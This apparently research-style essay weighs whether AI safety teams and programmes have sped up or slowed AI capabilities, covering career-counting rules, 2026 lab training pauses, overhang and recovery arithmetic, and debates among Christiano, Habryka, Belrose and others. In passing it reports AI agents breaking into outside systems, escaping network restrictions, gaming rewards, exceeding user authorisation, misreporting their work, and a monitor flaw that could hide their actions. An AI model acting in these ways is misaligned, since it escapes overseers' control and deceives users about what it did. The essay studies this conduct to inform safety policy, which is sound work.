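Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, estimated that an additional typical MATS scholar working on safety is worth five to ten typical capability researchers, partly because most capability researchers were working on things with little bearing on advanced AI, such as image generation. Someone at MATS has since put the break-even point at about one safety researcher for every 100 capability researchers, while allowing that one to ten isn't unreasonable. By either figure, eight safety researchers for each capability researcher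 is an excellent result.

However, alumni who go into capability work may not be typical capability researchers. Those who join a frontier lab work on exactly what safety researchers worry about, and they may bring the foresight that Barnes's argument is about.

Another defender of the programmes used a hypothetical example with 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capability to safety researchers improves from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. But the number of capability researchers also grows by 5%, and N depends on that increase, not on the ratio. Whether the programme is worthwhile depends on how much the extra 500 safety researchers reduce the risk.

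### Moves in each direction

Nobody publishes a list of researchers who have moved between safety and capability work, so the evidence consists of well-known cases. Amodei went from writing about safety to leading work on GPT-3. John Schulman, whose part in ChatGPT is disputed, cared about safety and built products. Ilya Sutskever moved in the other direction when he became co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023. He left the following year and started Safe Superintelligence, which is hard to put in either category because it aims to build superintelligence safely.

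Departures are better documented because people announce them. Mint reported that Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, quit in February 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, an October 2026 newsletter, discusses the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. These cases are weak evidence about movement into capability work, but they reduce the number of safety staff, and a company may recruit replacements from its own capability teams.

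### One career under three rules

Suppose a researcher reads about the dangers of AI at university, spends two years on a lab's safety team, and then spends three years training larger models at the same lab. How much of that capability work should count as an effect of the safety field?

Counting by job title gives two years of safety work and three of capability work, and attributes none of the capability work to the safety field. The staff figures use this rule, which is easy to apply but would also treat Amodei's work on GPT-3 as unrelated to the safety field.

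Counting by what first drew her in attributes all three years to the safety field. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey offers some evidence about what draws people in. It asked people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers. Of the respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving supported, most often a university group (25%) or 80,000 Hours (20%).

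But if four influences each get full credit for someone's career, that career counts four times. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, was given a book about existential risk as a new student at Harvard, joined a weekly discussion group, attended a workshop and a bootcamp, and did an internship before several people persuaded him to join the company. The survey also focused on people working to reduce catastrophic risks, so it would have missed many whom the same influences led into ordinary capability work.

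Counting by what she would otherwise have done requires a guess about her life without the safety field. If she would have trained models for all five years, the field took two years away from capability work. If she would have become a biologist, it added three. Let p be the probability that she would have done capability work anyway. The expected change in capability work, in years, is

change = 3 − 5p

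| Rule | Capability years charged to the safety field |
|---|---|
| By job title | 0 |
| By what first drew her in | +3 |
| By what she would otherwise have done, if a biologist (p = 0) | +3 |
| By what she would otherwise have done, if even odds (p = 0.5) | +0.5 |
| By what she would otherwise have done, if a capability researcher (p = 1) | −2 |

The sign changes at p = 0.6, even if she is partly replaceable. If somebody else would have done a fraction q of her work in any capability job she took or turned down, the expression becomes (1 − q)(3 − 5p), which is closer to zero but has the same sign.

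Only the last of the three rules matches N, but it is also the only one that nobody can apply by reading a CV. Kidd argued in 2023 that p is high for MATS scholars. The typical scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, only 10% were undergraduates, and he believed most would have worked in AI regardless. But he also said that the programme recruits mainly through the AI safety and effective altruism communities and selects people motivated by reducing the risk from AI. Some of those people might have stayed away from AI companies if nobody had offered them a way to work on safety.

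Researchers can at least ask alumni what would have happened without a programme. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, one respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Another, from the interpretability organisation Timaeus, found the question very hard, but guessed that something like Timaeus's research agenda would have appeared anyway, more than a year later. The analyst who collected the 647 profiles also wanted to measure what the programmes had changed, but he didn't know how and asked readers for ideas.

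## How much do safety teams slow down training and release?

Any estimate of safety teams' net effect has to weigh delays against the ideas and careers that may have sped AI up. Until recently, outsiders knew of almost no such delays. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed at least eight delays to training or release. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to disclose.

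### What stopped, and for how long

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also held back its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting in September. The hold on the largest run lasted at least ten days, since it was in force on 18 August, and more than a month if it dates from the break-in.

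Anthropic's models also got into outside computer systems without permission during testing, so the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the pause lasted several weeks and most of the training had resumed by the end of August. It also discloses that Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them.

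On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that Astra was not the model that had reached the chatbot.

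The longest delay to a planned training run came in November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic may extend the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

| Company and month (2026) | What stopped | For how long | What set it off |
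|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Three days of Mythos Preview training, thrown away | 3 days | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Checks falling behind the number of new environments |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks | The break-in, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
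| OpenAI, until 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least 10 days | The same |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unauthorised access during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | An agent reaching the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Internal safety tests |
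| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | A decision to require better security and alignment |

### What caused the delays

Incidents set off half of these delays, but safety staff played a part in those too. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes in September, according to Mint. A company without such a system might not have noticed the problem or paused. OpenAI also would not have had its other reason for slowing down in August if nobody had tested how well Astra could hack.

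Safety testing also helped cause the incidents. Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure their hacking ability, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the same kind of test. Without these tests, there might have been no incidents that summer and no pauses. N includes every effect of having safety teams, so it includes slowdowns caused by their accidents, though it seems perverse to credit the teams for those.

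GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of safety staff stopping a release. It was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Even so, a company with no safety team might also have held the model back, though perhaps for less time, because customers do not want an assistant that lies about its work.

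Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. Two protests against the company can't have caused it either, because they came after the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe lab. But according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already said that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. Earlier criticism may have influenced the decision, and so may the summer's incidents, which had made everyone in the industry more cautious.

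### Why a two-week pause is not two weeks of lost progress

A pause can delay progress by more or less than its announced length. The delay is shorter when other capability work continues. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during OpenAI's August pause. If the stopped training accounted for 40% of the company's progress (an invented figure), a two-week pause would delay that progress by about six days. Amodei's essay likewise acknowledged that smaller-scale research would offset some but not all of the six-week pause, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

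But many of OpenAI's workloads were still paused after the two weeks because engineers had to move each one to a more secure environment. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". If later work depends on a paused run, the whole programme may be delayed by the full length of the pause.

Pausing a training run delays it but usually loses little completed work, because developers save copies of the model as they go and can restart from the latest one. Anthropic's February rollback was an exception, but it discarded only three days of training, and the company wanted to remove what the model had learned in that time.

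Rivals also keep working. Suppose a leading lab would reach some capability on day a, and its nearest rival would reach it on day b. If the leader slips by x days, the date on which somebody first has the capability moves by

industry delay = min(x, b − a).

If the leading lab is 30 days ahead, a 42-day slip delays the industry by only 30 days. A slip at a lab that is not in the lead does not delay the industry. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By the formula, a six-week slip at the leading lab might delay the industry by the full six weeks, or a rival might take the lead halfway through.

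The formula treats b as fixed, which is too simple. A leader's rivals study its releases and use them to raise money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A slower leader may therefore slow the labs behind it as well. Rivals may also pause at the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did last summer, which makes the lead between them matter less.

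Customers saw little of this. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, while some of the company's training environments were still closed. The model had probably finished training some time before, as *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* points out, so the closure could not have delayed it. A training pause affects products months later, if at all, and by then the lab may have made up part of the time.

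A delay of the same length also holds back more capability when progress is faster. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that is right, a six-week delay now holds back about as much capability as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

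### When safeguards make a release possible

The safety work that delayed Astra also allowed OpenAI to release it. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities, a model at the Critical level of hacking ability needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI spent several weeks building and testing them. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models could attack nearby security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model, but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

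How much of this counts as a delay depends on what OpenAI would have done with an unprotected Astra. If it would have released the model anyway, the safeguards cost several weeks. If the government, the company's lawyers or its large customers would have blocked an unprotected model, the safeguards brought the release forward. Let s be the days that safeguards take, and suppose that without them there is a probability q that somebody forces the company to hold the model back for g days. Then

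expected delay due to safeguards = s − qg.

Suppose the safeguards take 30 days and a government hold would last 60. The safeguards then delay the release on average if the chance that they prevent a hold is below one half, and speed it up if the chance is higher. Nobody knows that chance, but it is not negligible, since the American government had already held up several models that summer.

Anthropic is in a similar position. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported in November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models but was still updating its Mythos and Fable lines. According to Tech Trenches, the hold covers some newer models and lasts until the classifiers that detect misuse improve. The people who build those classifiers will end the delay by making them work well enough.

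Even the April freeze was partly overdue maintenance. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments that month, and the problems included broken tasks and faulty configuration as well as rewards that a model could cheat. A capability team would also want those fixed, because a model learns little from a task that doesn't work.

### Staff and computing power

Safety work can slow capabilities progress by diverting people and chips, even when it doesn't stop a training run or release. In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its security team directed the effort, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Teams could return once they met set criteria, and most had by early summer. These engineers build features for customers, so moving them probably hurt Anthropic's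 products and revenue more than its models' capabilities. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, which affects capabilities more directly, but Anthropic did not say how many.

The moves announced in November take staff from the teams that build the models. Nolan reported that dozens of technical staff had left reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. Earlier in the year, Glass.ai estimated that Anthropic had 119 full-time safety staff in total. If the moves last, they may slow Anthropic by more than the six weeks, though some of the work, such as making the models harder to steal, also protects its commercial position.

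OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. That is a much smaller share of the company's total computing power. If monitored work took up 30% of the total, for instance, the monitoring would use another 6%.

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but reportedly never delivered it. Even if it had, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company bought more chips. An estimate of the slowdown that took the pledge at face value would have counted a large diversion from capability work that apparently never happened.

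The spending on monitoring will probably last longer than the pledge. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, so a research team can't run such an experiment without putting resources into monitoring. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had to compete for chips with teams that could do their work without it.

### How far can a safety team stop anything?

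Safety staff can now stop a single run without asking the chief executive. Under OpenAI's August rules, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. But in September, Mint reported, the training run ended about two and a half hours after the alert. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research also found a monitoring flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards in production, but the reviewers had not verified this.

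A company's leaders decide whether to pause for longer. Written policies were supposed to limit their discretion, and the best known was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported. It had always kept the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar promises, but many people had read the policy as a promise to pause even if no other developer did.

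Anthropic announced its longest training delay nine months after it withdrew the pledge, so a company can slow down without having promised to. Nobody knows whether the old policy would have forced a longer or earlier pause. Without it, the length of any pause is up to whoever is in charge at the time, who will have rivals a few months behind and, since November, shareholders to answer to. OpenAI's framework is firmer, because a Critical rating brought extra requirements for Astra, but OpenAI itself decided when Astra had met them.

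Shareholders have not been an obstacle so far. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement and were up 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so some of the rise was unrelated to the delay. Investors may also have concluded that a six-week delay would not matter much.

Public statements are a poor guide to how much a lab has slowed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Yet Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that it had closed its riskier training environments for several weeks, so it had probably slowed part of its training while saying it had no need to. It is also unclear whether the November delay slowed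 Anthropic at all. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that only Anthropic knows the original date.

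For people who want AI development halted, these delays are too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction but thinks that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. No safety team has the authority to do that, and Amodei, who controls a frontier lab, considers it infeasible and undesirable. Besides the delay, he has offered to try a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts.

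## Would a delay now be made up by faster progress later

A lab that stops training for a month does not necessarily reach its later milestones a month late. By the time it starts again it may have more chips, more money and a backlog of untried ideas, so for a while it may progress faster than it would have done. People call this unused potential an overhang. They disagree about how much of a delay it wipes out, and N counts only the days still missing when a capability arrives:

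net delay = delay × (1 − recovered share).

The recovered share is the fraction of a delay that faster progress later makes up. If a lab loses 30 days and later makes up 60% of them, the net delay is 12 days. If the lab makes up all 30 days, the share is 1 and the capability arrives on its original date. The share can also be negative, for example when a long stop drives away customers and staff and the lab falls further behind.

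The same correction applies to speed-ups. A method that gets products released earlier may use up gains that other people would soon have made, and progress then slows until the old trend catches up. If most of a delay or speed-up is later offset in this way, both the harm that critics attribute to RLHF and the benefit that defenders attribute to pauses are smaller.

### Chips, abilities and money

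People who talk about an overhang usually mean computing power. Chip makers keep improving and selling chips during a pause in training, so developers who resume can buy more computation for the same money. In the discussion of *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post, one participant called a recent chip shortage very strong evidence that no sharp jump would follow a pause. Another thought a shortage suggested the opposite. Suppose everyone stops for three years while Nvidia releases three generations of graphics card, each four times as good at running models as the one before. A billion dollars would then buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing power. This assumes one generation a year, but Nvidia has released them about every two years, which would make the gain about 8 times. A pause of a few weeks would gain almost nothing this way.

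An overhang can also consist of abilities that models already have but few people have noticed. Christiano relied on this kind of overhang when he argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He compared holding RLHF back to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them. That might lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the harm they do.

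Early notice also has drawbacks. Besides the lost time, Habryka worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race. He thought both companies were less careful than the existing labs and expected regulation to be much harder once they were committed. Another reader thought that large companies might welcome rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow, and that a public startled by chatbots and image generators would support such rules.

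A safety team that blocks a release can create this second kind of overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, distinguishes stopping training from stopping release. A lab that only stops releasing models can still learn how to build stronger ones, while society loses much of its chance to prepare for them. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this description, although the company said enough about the model that people are unlikely to underestimate it as badly as they did GPT-3.

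Investment can also arrive late and all at once. Christiano argued that slowing the growth of training runs should lead to faster growth later, from a lower starting level. He thought it significantly better if the runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than if they cost $1 billion. He did not give the arithmetic, but suppose that investors, once convinced, will pay up to $100 billion for a single run. A rush of money can then make $1 billion runs a hundred times larger, but $10 billion runs only ten times larger. With the smaller jump, researchers are less likely to meet a model far beyond anything they have studied.

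The argument assumes that the money is coming anyway. When Habryka said that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion of investment in AI, Christiano replied that it would be more reasonable to ask how many dollars it had moved forward and by how long. If some of the money would never have come, spending more early makes AI arrive sooner, and there is less of a later rush for the early spending to prevent.

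### Catching up after a month's stop

Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, or about 14% a month (5^(1/12) ≈ 1.14). A lab that stops for a month and then trains the model it had planned will be a month behind the trend. It can catch up by making the run 14% larger, if it has the chips and the money. If chip supply is the limit, the run stays at its planned size and the lab stays a month behind.

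A lab may also recover only part of the delay. Because growth compounds, the share it recovers is the logarithm of the factor by which it can enlarge its run, divided by the logarithm of the factor it needs. A lab that needs a 14% larger run to make up a month but can manage only 7% recovers log 1.07 / log 1.14, or about half of the month. The increase needed depends heavily on the length of the stop and somewhat on the growth rate.

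| Length of the stop | Increase needed if runs grow 5 times a year | Increase needed if runs grow 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6% | 4% |
| 1 month | 14% | 10% |
| 6 weeks | 20% | 13% |
| 1 year | 5 times as large | 3 times as large |

Money probably did not limit the leading labs in 2026. According to *Dario Amodei near end of exponential*, an online summary of an interview from February, Anthropic's revenue grew from about $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion during 2025, and January 2026 added several billion more. Investors bought its shares in November knowing that it had put off pretraining. Such a company can probably pay for a training run that is 14% or 20% larger. But the same summary says that a lab that stops training would be profitable for about two months and then obsolete.

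Chips and the power to run them are a tighter constraint. According to the summary, the industry's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, is 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and 30 to 40 in 2027, which is roughly threefold growth in a year. These figures are rounded and second-hand, but they allow a rough check. Construction continues while one lab pauses, so supply grows by about 10% during a one-month stop. If the lab's own supply keeps pace and it gives the delayed run the same share of its chips as before, the run can be 10% larger. The lab then recovers log 3 / log 5, or about 68%, of the delay, which shrinks a 30-day delay to about 10 days. To recover the rest, the lab would have to take chips that serve customers or other research. That may be hard, because according to the summary, a lab that underestimates demand for its products is profitable but short of computing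 power.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and chip supply grows only threefold, training must take up a rising share of all chips, which cannot continue for long. Once that share stops rising, the size of a run depends mainly on which chips exist when it starts. A lab that resumes after a month's pause then has almost the same chips it would have had without the pause, so its next run can be almost as large.

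But more chips do not replace lost experience. Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts post describes two simplified models. In one, a lab that resumes after a pause jumps to the point it would have reached without it. In the other, the lab continues at its old rate, so it stays behind by the length of the pause. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but does not know where. He argues that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. He adds that better models lead to further progress because they speed up research directly and bring in revenue, investors, researchers and useful data. A pause interrupts this, which makes full recovery less likely.

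Stein-Perlman would like to know how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. A small difference would mean that progress depends mostly on chips and money, so a lab can catch up quickly after a delay. He also doubts that history offers a good comparison, which would have to be a technology whose developers were spending more every year until some outside event stopped them.

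The share of the delay made up later probably differed even between OpenAI's two pauses. Other research carried on during the August pause, so researchers could collect ideas to use in the delayed run. The September pause included tool use, so it would have interrupted any research that depended on agents. Business Standard reported that, according to OpenAI, its agents can complete some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. When agents do more of the research, less of it continues during a pause that includes them, so fewer ideas are waiting to be used when the pause ends.

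### Would a pause backfire?

Some people go further and say that a pause would do harm. The post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* criticizes them for often not saying whether they mean that the overhang would make a pause harmful on balance, or only that a pause would help less than a simple estimate suggests. Showing that faster progress later would make up most of the delay establishes only the weaker claim. To establish the stronger one, someone has to show that the abrupt progress afterwards is dangerous enough to outweigh whatever time the pause gained. Stein-Perlman compares progress spread over two years with two years of no progress followed by an instant jump to the same point. The strongest models arrive on the same date either way, but after a jump nobody has had time to study the intermediate models.

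Nora Belrose argued the stronger claim in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thinks countries very probably could not agree on a worldwide pause, and that pauses in only some places would do more harm than good. She would oppose a worldwide pause even if it were possible, because she thinks it would very likely need a world government, which might become a permanent tyranny. She put the chance of that at 30–40% if efforts to bring about such a pause succeeded, compared with a 1–2% risk of catastrophe from technical alignment failure. She listed sudden progress after a pause second among its dangers, so the overhang matters to her case, but someone who rejected her estimate of tyranny would reject most of her case against a worldwide pause.

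A critic who wrote another essay for the same debate agreed that pausing and then lifting every limit would make a sudden jump more likely, but said nobody was proposing that. The critic wanted immediate limits on dangerous models as a step towards a lasting international agreement. Belrose replied that a stop-gap measure is temporary by definition, and that the critic could not assume an agreement would follow.

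Her reply is a stronger argument against safety teams than against treaties. Stein-Perlman says that an overhang leads to rapid progress only if the restriction ends suddenly and labs can catch up. A lab's own pause nearly always ends suddenly, as OpenAI's did on 1 October, although a lab could choose to resume in stages. An international agreement could also cover chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage. A government could limit chip production, which a safety team can't do, and so leave fewer spare chips when the limit ended.

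Stein-Perlman also says that the overhang objection clearly does not apply to some ways of slowing AI, such as letting ideas spread less. Stein-Perlman is writing about training runs that labs could suddenly make larger, and withholding an idea does not build up a stock of chips. Christiano expected the absence of RLHF to create a different kind of overhang, in which existing models are underused until somebody finds the missing idea. A safety researcher who keeps a useful result private, as Soares recommends, therefore risks a sudden improvement in what models can do, but not a sudden increase in their size.

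Katja Grace argued against versions of the overhang argument in her 2022 AI Impacts essay on slowing AI, where she listed it among the reasons people had given her for not trying. She suspected that many of them treated any force as either zero or unlimited, so a delay that could not last forever counted as no delay at all. Unused potential can also take years to attract people. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Potential in AI is unlikely to go unused for eleven years, because today's AI labs search constantly for anything that will improve a model, and penicillin had no equivalent. But a temporary delay can still gain time, because a recovered share of 0.7 leaves almost a third of the delay in place.

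The share of an effect that later disappears can differ between speed-ups and delays, and this can change the sign of N. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team's methods speed the industry up by 20 days and its pauses slow it down by 10, so that N is +10 before any recovery. If the speed-up came mostly from attracting investors who would have come later anyway, 70% of it might disappear, leaving 6 days. If the pauses meant losing experience that extra money can't replace, only 20% of the delay might disappear, leaving 8 days. N is then −2, meaning the team has slowed AI down.

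### Is a week worth the same at every date?

Christiano had another reason for not minding a small speed-up. In a footnote to his 2023 post, he wrote that having a public awakening like ChatGPT's a week earlier was not a major harm, and might even be a benefit, because few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018. He expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, since only those will deceive people or game their rewards in ways worth studying.

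Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two arguments for this view: results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems can do some of the alignment research themselves. Taken to its conclusion, the view suggests going as fast as possible until AI is almost dangerous and then stopping to do the safety work, which Grace had also heard proposed. That plan depends on being able to stop. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said that the world may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

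Belrose offered the years before GPT-3 as evidence of what a pause would be like. By her account, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued on forums and occasionally ran toy experiments. She said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had since admitted that its efforts in that period failed. One reader answered that an approach can fail and still have been worth trying, and that if the institute was right about how hard alignment is, its efforts were never very likely to succeed. Her account is also unfair to the toy experiments, because RLHF, which she counted among alignment's great strides, first worked on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017.

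Halt advocates can reply that an extra week is useful for more than safety research. Suppose someone delays AI by a week in 2018 and nobody makes up the lost time. Every later stage then also arrives a week late. Researchers who study advanced models gain nothing, because they spend no longer with each generation of models. But the people persuading governments, training new researchers or negotiating a treaty have an extra week before the dangerous systems arrive. This is true, although some of that work also had to wait for stronger models. Business Standard attributed the new agreement among AI executives in September 2026 partly to incidents in which existing models behaved unexpectedly in real computer systems. Few governments would have negotiated about such systems in 2018.

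Recovery also makes the date of a delay important, because labs have more time to catch up after an early one. Suppose, for illustration, that labs close half of any gap every year. A week lost in 2018 would have shrunk to about 40 minutes by 2026, while a week lost six months before a dangerous capability arrives would still delay it by about five days. Speed-ups would fade in the same way, so most of any speed-up from RLHF in 2022 would have disappeared by now, but almost all of the delay from a pause in late 2026 would remain.

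If late days are also worth more to safety researchers, then c, the risk added by each day of earlier arrival, was smaller in 2018 than it is now. Adding days together to get N ignores this difference. A safety field that sped AI up by ten days when researchers could do little with the time, and slowed it down by ten days when they badly needed it, would have an N of zero but would still have reduced the risk.

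### Amodei's change of view

Anthropic's chief executive thinks extra time would be more useful now than it would have been three years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that slowing AI had made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so he compared trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment.

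Amodei applied the same test but changed his answer because the models had changed. In particular, he said, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right about the timing, the six weeks by which Anthropic later delayed pretraining equal between 12% and 23% of the time left before such a swarm is possible.

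Amodei's account of 2023 is open to question. Much of what the labs did during their 2026 pauses was ordinary security work, such as moving training to more secure environments and monitoring what agents do. Engineers could have started on some of it in 2023, using models too weak to be dangerous, and might then have avoided some of the summer's trouble. He is more persuasive about research on deception, which needs a model capable of deceiving people.

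Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. This conclusion suits the head of a leading lab, though other people with the same interests had reached the opposite one. By November he had gone further and suggested that legislation should include speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over all the work of improving AI. In the same essay he described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

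Lifland agrees that time is valuable now but thinks Amodei underestimates how much of it people need. He and his colleagues do not believe that the world is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping with the research. If negotiations with China failed, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, so little of the delay would be made up. On this view, whether Anthropic makes up its six weeks matters less than whether the pause makes a longer one easier to agree on.

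## What numbers have been put on the effect, and why do they differ?

To work out what remains of a speed-up after later progress has offset part of it, we need to know its original size. Most of the figures given for safety research, in days, weeks or dollars, come from the argument between Christiano and Habryka in early 2023. Both called their figures guesses, but the arithmetic behind them shows which assumptions separate an effect of a few days from one of a few months.

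### Christiano's few days

Long after he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano added a footnote about his own effect on AI progress. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped progress up by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree. Four years is 1,461 days, so if progress runs 0.3% faster for that long, the field arrives at the same point

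0.003 × 1,461 ≈ 4.4 days

early. "A few tenths" could mean anything from 0.2% to 0.5%, which gives 3 to 7 days.

He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top 10. If 100 people each sped progress up by 0.3%, they would account for 30% of it, so his estimate implies that a small group is responsible for a large share of progress. If progress is less concentrated, someone with his rank would have contributed less.

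The footnote covers early work on training language models as well as RLHF, so some of the 4.4 days comes from work that most people would call capability research. Christiano said in the discussion that the best argument against people like him was about their part in training language models, and that he found this disagreement more interesting than the one about RLHF.

### Habryka's ten billion dollars

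Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this totally unreasonable and doubted that ChatGPT's reception had even raised OpenAI's valuation by that much.

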